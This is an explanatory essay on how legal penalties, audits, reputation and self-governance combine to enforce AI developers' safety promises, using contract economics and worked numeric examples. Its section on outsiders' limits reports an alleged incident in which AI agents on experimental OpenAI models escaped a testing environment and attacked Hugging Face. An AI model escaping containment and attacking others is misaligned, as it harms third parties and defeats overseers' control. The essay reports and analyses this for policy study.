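# How formal and informal enforcement combine in the assurance of AI systems

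## Assurance, enforcement, and what makes two mechanisms substitutes or complements

Assurance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the evidence and checking that give outsiders justified confidence in claims about the system's safety. Most of these claims come from the company that built the system, which knows much more about it than customers, regulators or the public do. Checking changes little if a developer loses nothing when a claim proves false, so assurance depends on enforcement. Formal enforcement works through written rules and authorised third parties, such as auditors, regulators and courts. Informal enforcement works through loss of trust, future business or standing, and through rules an organisation sets for itself. Scholars of contracts and organisations have long disputed whether the two kinds strengthen or interfere with each other. The dispute now matters for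 the companies that train the most capable AI models, because governments have begun to attach legal duties to promises those companies first made voluntarily.

### What developers claim and why outsiders cannot check it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "frontier" AI as any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Its developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Much of what a developer claims about safety appears in its safety framework, its published rules for testing models and limiting severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, makes such a framework compulsory for some developers. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and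 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds for judging a model capable of catastrophe, the measures against that risk, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the handling of models that the company uses only internally.

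Some of these claims are about a model, such as its score on a test of hacking ability. Others are about the company, such as that staff watch experimental models closely or that it carried out a review before a release. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but they can't learn anything about the review from its answers.

Brundage and colleagues think more openness would not close this gap. Developers have good reason to keep many details confidential, since a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to break it. Much of the remaining information takes an expert to interpret. A developer may run its most dangerous system only in-house, where tests of public products would miss it. Outsiders seldom learn the exact conditions of a published test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers that give assessors more access typically do so under individually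 negotiated contracts, and they keep considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Opacity can also make it hard for regulators to enforce legal requirements at all, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024).

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Nobody outside the company could have tested an assurance about oversight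 beforehand, and if OpenAI's account is right, the company itself overestimated what its monitoring would catch. Assurance therefore has to detect honest error as well as deceit.

*Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes assurance as a collection of techniques for measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of AI products, services, organisations or professionals, and says the ecosystem supporting it is still at an early stage. Such techniques are valuable largely because they can distinguish between developers who make similar claims. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which a careless developer spends less on safeguards than a careful one but makes similar claims, and buyers who cannot see the difference have no reason to reward the careful one.

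### Who detects a breach and who punishes it

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices, using non-public information. The auditor may confirm a specific statement, such as how much computing power went into a model, or compare the company's conduct with a standard. Auditors mainly detect problems. They can refuse to endorse a claim, or can publish an adverse finding, but the finding harms the developer only if a customer, insurer or official acts on it.

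Contracts rely on the customer for enforcement. A hospital that builds a service on a developer's model can write safety terms into the agreement, watch for failures in its own use, and respond by withholding payment, ending the deal or suing for damages. It has much less opportunity to notice a failure that injures only people it has no dealings with, and less reason to pursue it.

A regulator can look for violations itself. The main example for frontier models is the AI Office of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema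 of the software company Veeam, quoted in the article, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August.

The AI Office relies partly on reports from others to detect violations. Insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The general public also has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Office's own capacity is modest. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect.

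Courts rely on a plaintiff or a public prosecutor to detect a breach and bring it to them, sometimes with legal power to compel answers. A judge then decides the punishment, which may be damages, a penalty or an order to change conduct. In the Hugging Face case, California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proved. No court had ruled on these claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) was published.

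Reputational enforcement has no official body to detect or judge breaches. Victims, journalists, researchers and former employees bring them to light, and then customers leave, recruits go elsewhere and partners ask for better terms. Nobody sets the size of the penalty or hears the developer's defence first, and a breach that never becomes public does no harm to the developer's reputation.

Under self-governance, the company's own safety staff detect the breach, and its executives or board can delay a release, cancel a project or discipline those responsible. They see more than any outsider, but they also work for the company that loses money if a release is delayed.

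### Voluntary promises with legal force

SB 53 is the clearest of several arrangements that combine formal and informal enforcement. It leaves a developer largely free to choose the rules in its safety framework, but makes breaking them unlawful. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The attorney general brings the case. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

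Publication also gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's May 2026 framework with the documents accompanying its later models. The framework provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The group found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra and accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI disputes this. It had assessed the models under a different internal scheme, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report that relays the magazine Fortune. The group could identify the alleged breach from public documents because it involved missing information, but it could not have detected a skipped test if the documents had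 been complete.

A promise can acquire legal force even where no statute mentions safety frameworks. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack rests on general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. In Europe, by contrast, the law imposes a duty to label AI-generated content, and a voluntary code offers a way to meet it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August. The duty also binds companies that haven't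 signed, but signing gives a company a documented way to show that it complies.

### The test for complements and substitutes

Brundage and colleagues write that auditing complements internal safety practices and regulation. In everyday English, this means that audits belong alongside them rather than in place of them. Economists use the word more strictly. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) call activities complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. Their essay, *Complementarities and Systems*, is about why Japanese management practices often failed when foreign firms copied them one at a time.

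For two mechanisms that are either present (1) or absent (0), let F(a, b) be the result of interest, such as the share of developers who keep their safety promises. The first position stands for legal penalties and the second for reputation. The two are complements if

F(1,1) − F(0,1) > F(1,0) − F(0,0).

Law and reputation are complements if law adds more where reputation is already at work (the left side) than where it is not (the right side). If the inequality runs the other way, they are substitutes. If the sides are equal, neither mechanism affects the value of the other. (Milgrom and Roberts use a weak inequality, which counts the equal case as complementary.) Rearranging the terms gives F(1,1) − F(1,0) > F(0,1) − F(0,0), so if law makes reputation more valuable, reputation makes law more valuable by the same amount.

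When two mechanisms are substitutes in this sense, the second adds less than it would have added alone, but it may still be useful, and the two need not be interchangeable. Writing about organisational reform, Milgrom and Roberts warn that each of two complementary changes may be a waste of money by itself even though the pair is well worth having. A government that tries such changes one at a time could therefore abandon both.

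### A worked example

Suppose a developer saves S = 10 by skipping a safeguard. Outsiders find out with probability q = 0.2. If they do, the developer loses L to the law and R to reputation. A developer that weighs only expected gains and losses keeps the safeguard when

q(L + R) ≥ S.

With these numbers, the combined loss must be at least 50. Let F equal 1 if the developer complies and 0 if it does not.

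| Mechanisms in place | Expected loss if L = R = 30 | Complies? | Expected loss if L = R = 60 | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| Law only | 6 | No | 12 | Yes |
| Reputation only | 6 | No | 12 | Yes |
| Both | 12 | Yes | 24 | Yes |

When each loss is 30, law has no effect by itself but secures compliance once reputation is present, so the two are complements (1 − 0 > 0 − 0). When each loss is 60, law secures compliance by itself and adds nothing to reputation, so they are substitutes (1 − 1 < 1 − 0). Only the strength of each mechanism differs between the two cases. A general claim that legal and reputational enforcement are complements, or that they are substitutes, is therefore incomplete unless it also states how strong each one is relative to the temptation.

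Milgrom and Roberts explain this mathematically. If a result depends only on the sum of two inputs, the inputs are complements when the result rises more and more steeply as the sum grows (a convex function), and substitutes when it rises less and less steeply. Here, the developer's compliance stays at 0 until the combined loss reaches 50, then jumps to 1. If each mechanism imposes a loss of 30, compliance is 0 with neither mechanism, 0 with one and 1 with both, so the mechanisms are complements. If each imposes a loss of 60, one is enough to secure compliance and the second adds nothing, so they are substitutes.

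Other outcomes are possible when law and reputation differ in strength. With L = 60 and R = 30, law suffices on its own and reputation makes no difference with or without law, so the two do not interact. With L = 5 and R = 48, reputation alone yields an expected loss of 9.6, just short of the saving, and the small fine raises it to 10.6, just above the saving. A weak penalty can therefore change the outcome, but only where reputation almost suffices. This matters for actual statutes because their maximum penalties differ widely. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and less for a larger one, while the European ceiling is always at least 3 percent of turnover.

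The probability of detection matters as much as the size of the losses. If q falls to 0.1, the combined loss must reach 100, and the two mechanisms with L = R = 60 change from substitutes to complements. A second mechanism that looks redundant when breaches are fairly easy to detect may become necessary when they are harder to detect.

The sharp step arises because the example has only one developer. If many developers instead face savings spread evenly between 0 and 24, with L = R = 30, either mechanism alone secures compliance from a quarter of them and both together from half, so each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The mechanisms interact again if the savings cluster around a typical value. The example also holds q, L and R fixed, but an audit may raise q, and law may alter R by changing what each party can still obtain after trust breaks down.

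### Used together, or better together

The inequality is about whether each mechanism works better with the other. Whether organisations choose to use the two together is a separate question, but studies of business contracts have often treated an answer to one as an answer to the other.

*Trust and Governance* (Puranam and Vanneste, 2009) models how a manager decides how elaborate a contract or other formal arrangement to set up with a partner, given how much the two already trust each other. The model separates the benefits that trust and formal governance each bring from the ways they affect each other. Each can raise the value of the other, but formality can also damage trust, which is a form of crowding out (when a formal rule, penalty or payment weakens voluntary effort).

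If the manager wants a fixed, sufficient level of protection at the lowest cost, high trust leaves less for the contract to cover, so the contract is simpler. Across many such deals, simple contracts will accompany high trust even if neither mechanism affects the value of the other and there is no crowding out, so this pattern is not evidence that formality and trust work badly together. Under the same assumption, a pattern of complex contracts alongside high trust can arise only if contracts erode trust. If the manager instead maximises total benefits minus costs, and there is no interaction or crowding out, the level of trust does not affect the contract. The same observed pattern can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what the decision-makers were trying to achieve.

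Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, compared two common statistical tests that rely on different assumptions about how well firms choose their practices. The demand specification tests whether firms that use more of one practice also use more of the other, after allowing for their circumstances. It assumes that enough firms choose sensibly, and it can mislead when some unmeasured circumstance favours both practices. For example, a developer under heavy public scrutiny might hire outside auditors and write elaborate internal rules even if neither made the other more useful. The performance specification measures whether firms with both practices do better than the separate effects would predict. It needs enough firms that have chosen badly, because if every firm had picked its best combination, there would be no difference in results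 from which to measure the interaction.

In their simulations, the demand test was more reliable. The performance test too often detected an interaction where none existed, and it missed real ones when most firms had chosen well. Unmeasured circumstances can bias both tests. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, had earlier shown that the direction of this bias depends partly on how the unobserved returns to the two practices vary together.

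A study is more useful if it reports both whether formal and informal enforcement are used together and whether the combination goes with better results. Poppo and Zenger's (2002) *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?* examined purchases of information services. Managers tended to combine customised contracts with close, trust-based dealings, and the combination was associated with better results from the exchange. But the buyer and seller could both feel the effects of a breach, and the study did not measure harm to outsiders.

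Frontier AI provides much less evidence for either test. The inequality compares four situations, but there are so few developers that observers have seen roughly two. Before 2026, reputation and voluntary frameworks operated with little AI-specific law behind them, and since then they have operated with such law added. Nobody has observed a frontier developer under strong law with no reputation to lose. Models also became far more capable over the same period, so comparing the two situations does not isolate the law's effect.

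## The view that formal and informal enforcement replace each other

Scholars who treat formal and informal enforcement as substitutes start from the observation that in ordinary business, firms keep most of their promises to one another without a court's help. Some go further and claim that bringing in law can weaken the motives that already keep people honest. If so, a new law would achieve less than its penalties would lead one to expect, and in the worst case people would keep fewer promises than before.

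### Business dealings without courts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to learn when firms plan a deal in detail and when they threaten legal action. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept this. A packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its orders and found that about 60 percent of those from 1956 had no agreement on terms or no binding contract. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

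Other pressures led businesses to keep their agreements. The same salesman and purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. A seller who let a customer down got angry calls, lost repeat orders and was gossiped about at trade associations. Some industrial buyers sent their suppliers report cards, and a supplier's senior managers could act on the bad grades. Several businessmen also thought that insisting on a detailed contract did harm, because it showed distrust and the partner would then deliver only what the document required. A lawsuit often ended the relationship.

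These interviews are good evidence that firms can manage without suing, but weaker evidence that law damages trust, because Macaulay recorded what businessmen believed about contracts and did not compare similar deals with and without them. A shortage of lawsuits also does not prove that law had no effect. Macaulay observed that legal rights can shape a negotiation even when nobody mentions them, since claiming a right is different from begging a favour. He called the study preliminary and warned that his sample might be biased. Bozovic and Hadfield (2012) later conducted 30 interviews and found much the same habits in stable, traditional industries, but reported that industries with rapid innovation differed.

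The firms Macaulay studied did use formal contracts when the work was complex and long-lasting, or when a default could cause great injury. He expected airlines to demand precise, enforceable terms from aircraft makers, because a crash exposes an airline to lawsuits and terrible publicity. Car dealers whose franchises had been cancelled often sued the manufacturers, since the dealers had no future business with them to protect. This pattern fits the substitution view well, because people use the law when trust has ended or is not enough given the risk.

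In some trades, the members punish cheats themselves. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes New York diamond dealers who take disputes to arbitrators at their own club instead of to court. A dealer who defies a ruling risks expulsion, and news of the default reaches diamond exchanges elsewhere. *On the Determinants and Consequences of Informal Contracting* (Gil and Zanarone, 2015) gives the older example of medieval long-distance traders, who honoured contracts without reliable courts because they feared exclusion from the market. In such communities, a trader who cheats one partner loses the business of all the others, so the penalty can far exceed the value of the relationship with that partner.

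### Why honesty has to be profitable

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked how well this mechanism could work if courts enforced no contracts and managers cared only about money. In their model, buyers cannot judge a product's quality before they buy it. If a firm sells one buyer a poor product at the price of a good one, all buyers know by the next period and never rely on the firm's promises again.

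Even this is not enough to keep firms honest. Under perfect competition, the price of a good product just covers the cost of making it, so an honest firm earns no surplus from its future customers and loses nothing if they leave. Honesty is profitable only if buyers keep paying more than the good product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compare this price premium to "protection money". The premium's discounted value, summed over all future sales, must exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

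A reputation that brings in an extra m a year, starting next year, is worth m/r today to a developer with discount rate r. In the example from the previous section, reputation has to be worth 50 to secure compliance without law. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it must bring in an extra 2.5 a year. At 10 percent it must bring in 5, because the developer cares less about later years.

High profits attract new firms, but they cannot win customers with lower prices, because buyers take a low price to mean that a firm has too little to lose. Firms compete instead by spending money on assets that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, a fitted shop or an advertising campaign. On this account, these assets act as collateral, so a company's visible spending on its brand gives buyers some reason to believe its promises, even if the advertisements contain no information about the product.

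Klein and Leffler state three conditions for the mechanism to work. First, buyers must know which firm made the product. Otherwise one firm's cheating damages the whole industry, and the cheating firm bears only part of the loss. Second, a firm that has lost its reputation must not be able to re-enter the industry under a new name. Third, there must be no last period that everyone can foresee. A firm would certainly cheat in a known final period, so buyers would refuse to pay for quality in that period. The firm would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The premium can still work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day.

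In these accounts, a manufacturer, diamond dealer or shopper who suffers from a breach usually finds out soon, can punish it, and can tell others who will care. Macaulay adds that most industrial products could be tested on arrival, and that buyers could insure themselves or order from two suppliers, so a default was seldom a disaster.

Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions. They are few and well known, and could hardly start again under another name. But a customer cannot test a claim about internal monitoring the way a factory can test a machined part, and some of the people at risk are not customers. A developer that expects one very capable model to settle the competition might also see little future business worth protecting.

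### The fallback effect

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993 working paper, published as a journal article in 1994) explains how law could make matters worse. It models a firm that wants a worker to do work that is good in a broad sense, which a supervisor can recognise but nobody could prove to a judge. The firm can promise a bonus b for such work. This promise is a relational contract, which no court enforces and both sides keep because they value future dealings.

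Suppose first that no other kind of contract is available. Once the worker has done well, the firm could keep the bonus. The worker would then never trust it again, and the firm would lose its profit V from every later period, a stream worth V/r. It therefore pays as long as

V/r ≥ b.

Now add a contract that a court will enforce. It pays a bonus on something measurable, such as the number of units produced, which tracks good work imperfectly. A firm that breaks its promise no longer loses everything, because the worker will refuse further promises but may still accept the enforceable contract. Write V_F for the profit from that contract alone. This is the firm's fallback, what it can still obtain after trust has broken down. With V now standing for the profit from using both contracts together, the firm keeps its promise if

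(V − V_F)/r ≥ b.

A more accurate formal measure raises both V and V_F. It raises V_F by more, because the formal contract must provide all of the incentive under the fallback but only part of it under the combined arrangement. The gap between them therefore shrinks, and so does the largest bonus the firm can credibly promise. If the measure is close enough to perfect, the worker will not believe any promise of a bonus.

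The result reverses when the fallback is poor. If the formal contract alone would lose money, a firm that has destroyed trust can only shut down, so its fallback is worth zero. A somewhat better formal measure then leaves the fallback at zero but makes the working relationship more profitable, so the firm has more to lose and can promise a larger bonus. Baker and colleagues found cases in which neither contract was workable alone but the combination was.

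The table applies their formulas to the values from one of their illustrations, with a discount rate of 8 percent. Good work is worth 1 to the firm. "Distortion" is the variance in how strongly the formal measure responds to the worker's effort, so 0 means a perfect measure.

| Distortion in the formal measure | Promised bonus | Enforceable bonus | Firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal measure available | 0.69 | None | 0.056 |
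| 5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

A crude formal measure helps slightly, because it adds to the value of the relationship without giving the parties a workable alternative to it. As the measure improves, it undermines the informal promise faster than it makes up for the loss, and profit has halved by the time distortion falls to 1. Only a nearly perfect measure does better than trust. A reformer who improved the formal contract step by step would therefore see results get worse for some time before they got better.

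This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the worker will still sign an enforceable contract with a firm that has cheated. If the worker would instead refuse any further contract, the fallback is again zero and the formal contract can only help. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that formal contracts in practice also require some trust, such as an understanding that the firm won't cut the piece rate when workers produce more.

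Their main case study illustrates the favourable result. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers about half their income in piece rates and half in a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings. On their reading, piece rates made the workforce so productive that the company would have lost more by breaking its workers' trust than it would have saved by withholding the bonus. They describe such cases as consistent with the model, which is fair, because one cannot tell from a single company what would have happened under another pay scheme.

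### A weak law in the worked example

In the previous section's example, the fallback effect means that the developer's reputational loss R can vary with the law. Skipping the safeguard still saves S = 10, and the chance of detection is still q = 0.2. At R = 60, the expected reputational loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the saving, so reputation alone is enough to make the developer comply.

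A legislature adds a weak law with a penalty of L = 10. It also protects customers who deal with distrusted firms, perhaps by guaranteeing them compensation, so fewer leave after a scandal and R falls to 30. The expected loss becomes 0.2 × (10 + 30) = 8, and the developer skips the safeguard.

In the notation of the test for complements, adding law changes compliance by F(1,1) − F(0,1) = 0 − 1 = −1 with reputation and by F(1,0) − F(0,0) = 0 − 0 = 0 without it. Law and reputation are substitutes in an unusually strong sense, since adding law makes the developer less safe. With R down to 30, the legislature needs a penalty of at least 20 to restore compliance, and any lower penalty is worse than no law.

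This story is plausible where customers leave a distrusted firm mainly because they fear being harmed themselves, and where the law removes that fear. Compulsory insurance could remove it. An official certificate that any developer can get by meeting a minimum standard could also remove it, if buyers stopped asking about a developer's record because it had the certificate.

Replacement is much less plausible when a law punishes a developer without protecting its customers. California's SB 53 is largely such a law, since a hospital that stays with a developer it distrusts gets no compensation under the statute. Part of R also comes from people whom customer protection does not reach, such as researchers who refuse to work for a careless company. A law may also raise the chance of detection by forcing disclosure. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.25 in the example, the combined loss of 40 is again just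 enough to secure compliance. Experiments on fines concern a separate danger, that a penalty changes people's sense of obligation as well as their fallback options.

### Evidence from drilling and other contracts

Oil and gas companies often hire the same drilling contractors for successive offshore projects. Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, used this industry to study whether familiarity replaces strong formal incentives. A fixed-price contract gives the contractor such an incentive because it bears the cost of delays. Sparling (1995), in *Turnkey Drilling*, describes a turnkey form in which the contractor earns nothing until it has achieved specified objectives.

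Dealing with the same driller repeatedly could make a company more or less likely to choose a strong contract. The driller becomes less likely to exploit its customer, so a strong contract is less necessary, but both sides also learn how to write such a contract cheaply. Corts and Singh found that companies became less likely to choose fixed-price contracts as they dealt with a driller more often, and concluded that the first effect was larger. Because companies may give familiar drillers particular kinds of projects, Corts and Singh also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for isolating variation that does not come from such matching, and the result became stronger.

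This is some of the better evidence for substitution, but it is about which contracts firms chose, and under Puranam and Vanneste's model the same pattern can arise without any interaction between contracts and trust. The drilling companies that avoided fixed prices also still had legally binding contracts, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker formal incentives, both backed by courts. Results from other industries are mixed. Puranam and Vanneste list six studies, including the drilling study, in which more trust went with simpler formal arrangements, five in which it went with more complex ones, and one that found no relationship.

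The theory behind relational contracts has firmer support. Gil and Zanarone review a study by Macchiavello and Morjaria (2013) of Kenyan rose exporters, who sold to foreign buyers without formal contracts. When post-election violence disrupted some exporters' supplies, those exporters had to choose which buyers to satisfy, and they delivered more reliably to buyers whose future business was worth more. Exporters outside the violent area showed no such pattern, as one would expect if they could easily serve everyone.

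There is also evidence that a better fallback weakens informal promises. Gillan and colleagues (2009), whose study is also on Gil and Zanarone's list, found that large American companies more often had written employment agreements with their chief executives in industries where firms resembled one another. A company in such an industry can replace its chief executive more easily, so the executive has more reason to want the company's promises in writing.

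In that study, however, the better fallback came from the labour market, whereas the claim that matters for AI policy is that law itself improves the fallback and so erodes trust. Gil and Zanarone derived a related prediction about how the cost of formal contracts affects the use of informal ones, and in 2015 they knew of no study that had tested it. To test it, a researcher would have to measure both the cost of formal contracts and the use of informal ones, and establish what the parties would do after a breach. Baker and colleagues' model shows that law can erode trust in this way, but the studies reviewed here do not establish how often it does.

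### Two opposite policies for AI

The substitution view can support a policy of letting AI developers police themselves. President Trump is the policy's most prominent supporter. In September 2026 he and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, and he called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories left room for legislation only "over time". The best theoretical argument for this policy is based on the fallback effect. If developers already have a lot to lose from breaking a promise, a hasty law might reduce that loss by more than it adds in penalties.

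The same view can support replacing self-policing with law. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for mandatory government oversight of frontier development, including registration and licensing. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, went further, proposing a treaty to prohibit large concentrations of AI chips outside monitored facilities. Supporters of mandatory rules generally argue that voluntary commitments cannot survive competition. A developer that delays a release falls behind rivals that do not, so the temptation to weaken a promise grows just when the promise starts to matter. In the example, if competition raises the saving from 10 to 15, a reputation worth 60 no longer secures compliance, because the expected loss is still 12.

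Their disagreement is mostly about how much reputation achieves now. The more it achieves, the more trust a law could destroy through the fallback effect, so that effect can be ignored if reputation achieves almost nothing. The failure of self-policing is a strong argument for adding law, but not for abolishing what remains of self-policing, because even weak pressure from reputation lowers the penalty that the law needs.

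People who trust reputation to restrain developers and people who distrust it both have reason to dislike a weak law. The first group sees a law that could do damage for little gain, and the second sees a penalty that developers can afford to ignore. Advocates of mandatory approval therefore want larger fines along with independent audits against an outside standard and an authority that can block a release, so that a developer cannot profit from a missing safeguard and pay only if someone later notices. Others would rely on liability after harm has occurred. Approval in advance depends less on later detection, but it requires examiners who can tell a safe model from a dangerous one before anyone has used it.

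## The view that formal and informal enforcement reinforce each other

Scholars who see formal and informal enforcement as complements accept that firms rarely sue one another. But they argue that trust and reputation depend on a shared understanding of what each side promised, a way to discover broken promises, and some protection before the parties know each other well. Formal arrangements can provide all three, so they may matter a great deal even in relationships that never end up in court.

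### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Customers must be able to recognise a broken promise before they can punish it. In established trades, custom usually settles whether a promise has been broken. Hadfield and Bozovic (2016) give examples from California in *Scaffolding*, the published version of the interview study mentioned in the previous section. A maker of shopping bags told them that customers who order the wrong bag have to accept it. In the clothing trade, a manufacturer that fails to double-check a mistaken order bears the loss. The firms' written order forms contain neither rule.

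Firms working together on something new have no such customs to rely on. Of the 30 businesses in the study, 18 described partnerships that were important for innovation, such as one between a specialised chip manufacturer and a software developer. These firms put a lot of time and legal advice into their contracts and consulted them often when problems arose. Yet they did not expect to enforce the contracts in court, which they considered too slow and expensive. They relied on reputation and the threat of ending the relationship, as did the 12 firms that did not consider themselves innovative.

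Hadfield and Bozovic explain this by separating the writing of a contract from its enforcement. Models of relational contracts usually assume that both sides can recognize cheating, even if they could not prove it to a judge. But in novel work, partners can honestly disagree about what they owe each other. A detailed contract, and lawyers trained to interpret it, give them a common way to settle such disagreements. Each then knows which actions the other will treat as a breach, and therefore which would put the relationship at risk.

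Trust can also make a contract more useful. As Puranam and Vanneste point out, no clause covers every contingency. Partners may exploit the gaps if they distrust each other, but with trust they can use an imperfect clause as a starting point for adapting the deal.

In the interviews, the benefit came from the written terms and the reasoning around them, which supports a narrower claim than "courts strengthen trust". Other explanations are also possible. The researchers deliberately added firms they expected to be innovative, and all the firms in the other group were small, so size may account for part of the contrast.

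The worked example has so far assumed that everyone who learns of a skipped safeguard regards it as a breach. Suppose instead that they agree the developer broke a promise only with probability p. The expected reputational loss is then q × p × R. With q = 0.2 and R = 60, a perfectly clear promise (p = 1) gives an expected loss of 12, which outweighs the saving of 10. If half of all incidents end in an unresolved argument about what the developer meant (p = 0.5), the expected loss is only 6, less than the saving. The Midas Project had a specific promise to hold OpenAI to, and would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had made only a general promise to test models carefully.

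### Raising the chance of discovery

An audit can make reputation a stronger deterrent even if the auditor has no power to punish. Suppose a developer saves 10 units by skipping a safeguard but would suffer reputational damage worth 30 units if outsiders found out. With a 0.2 chance of discovery, the expected loss is 6, so the developer skips the safeguard. If an audit with published findings raises that chance to 0.4, the expected loss rises to 12, which is more than the developer would save, so the developer keeps the safeguard.

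| | No reputation to lose (R = 0) | Reputation worth 30 (R = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No audit (q = 0.2) | Expected loss 0: skips the safeguard | Expected loss 6: skips the safeguard |
| Audit without penalty (q = 0.4) | Expected loss 0: skips the safeguard | Expected loss 12: keeps the safeguard |

Audit and reputation are complements because the audit changes the outcome only when the developer has a reputation to lose. In that case, the audit raises the outcome from 0 to 1; otherwise, the outcome is 0 with or without the audit.

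An audit and reputation interact more strongly than a fine and a reputational loss do, because the two losses add together, whereas an audit multiplies the effect of whatever loss follows discovery. In the first section, a fine and a reputational loss of 30 each did not interact when many developers faced savings spread evenly between 0 and 24. Under the same assumption here, reputation alone secures compliance from a quarter of developers, the audit alone from none, and both together from half.

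The audit does not change the developer's decision if reputation is strong enough without it or much too weak. At R = 60, the developer complies even without an audit. At R = 20, the audit raises the expected loss from 4 to 8, which is still too little to make the developer comply. The findings must also reach people who will act on them. If half of the additional discoveries stay secret under the developer's contract with the auditor, the chance of public discovery rises only to 0.3. At R = 30, the expected loss is then 9, and the developer still skips the safeguard. The example does not address whether a developer can safely choose and pay its own auditor.

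Research on business contracts offers little direct evidence on this mechanism, because a buyer usually notices a late delivery or a faulty part without an auditor's help. The argument for it rests mostly on the arithmetic above and is strongest for promises that customers cannot check themselves.

### Protecting a relationship at its start

Reputation is weakest when a relationship is new and neither side has much to lose by ending it. Todd Zenger, one of the two researchers behind the 2002 study of information services, suggests in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* that managers often dismiss contracts because their relationships are already established, although the same contracts may have been vital at the beginning. The parties need less trust when they put whatever they can in writing, and this makes trust easier to form.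 If Zenger is right, interviews with a salesman and a purchasing agent who have dealt with each other for 25 years will miss much of what contracts do.

The example can show how this works over time. Suppose a new developer would lose only 20 in reputation, and an established one 60. A law adds a penalty of 30, and the chance of discovery is 0.2. The new developer's expected loss is 4 from reputation and 6 from the law, which together make 10, just enough to secure compliance. For the established developer, reputation alone gives an expected loss of 12, which is enough without the law. A researcher who looked only at established developers would think the law redundant, even though it had kept them compliant while they were building their reputations.

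This explanation holds only if the law leaves the reputational loss intact, which the fallback effect calls into question. The closest evidence comes from Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002), as described in *Informal contracting between and within firms* (Gil and Zanarone, 2017). In European countries of the former Soviet bloc, suppliers gave more trade credit (goods delivered before payment) when they believed that courts reliably enforced contracts. This association was weaker when a supplier and customer were locked into dealing with each other and would probably have continued under formal contracts after trust broke down.

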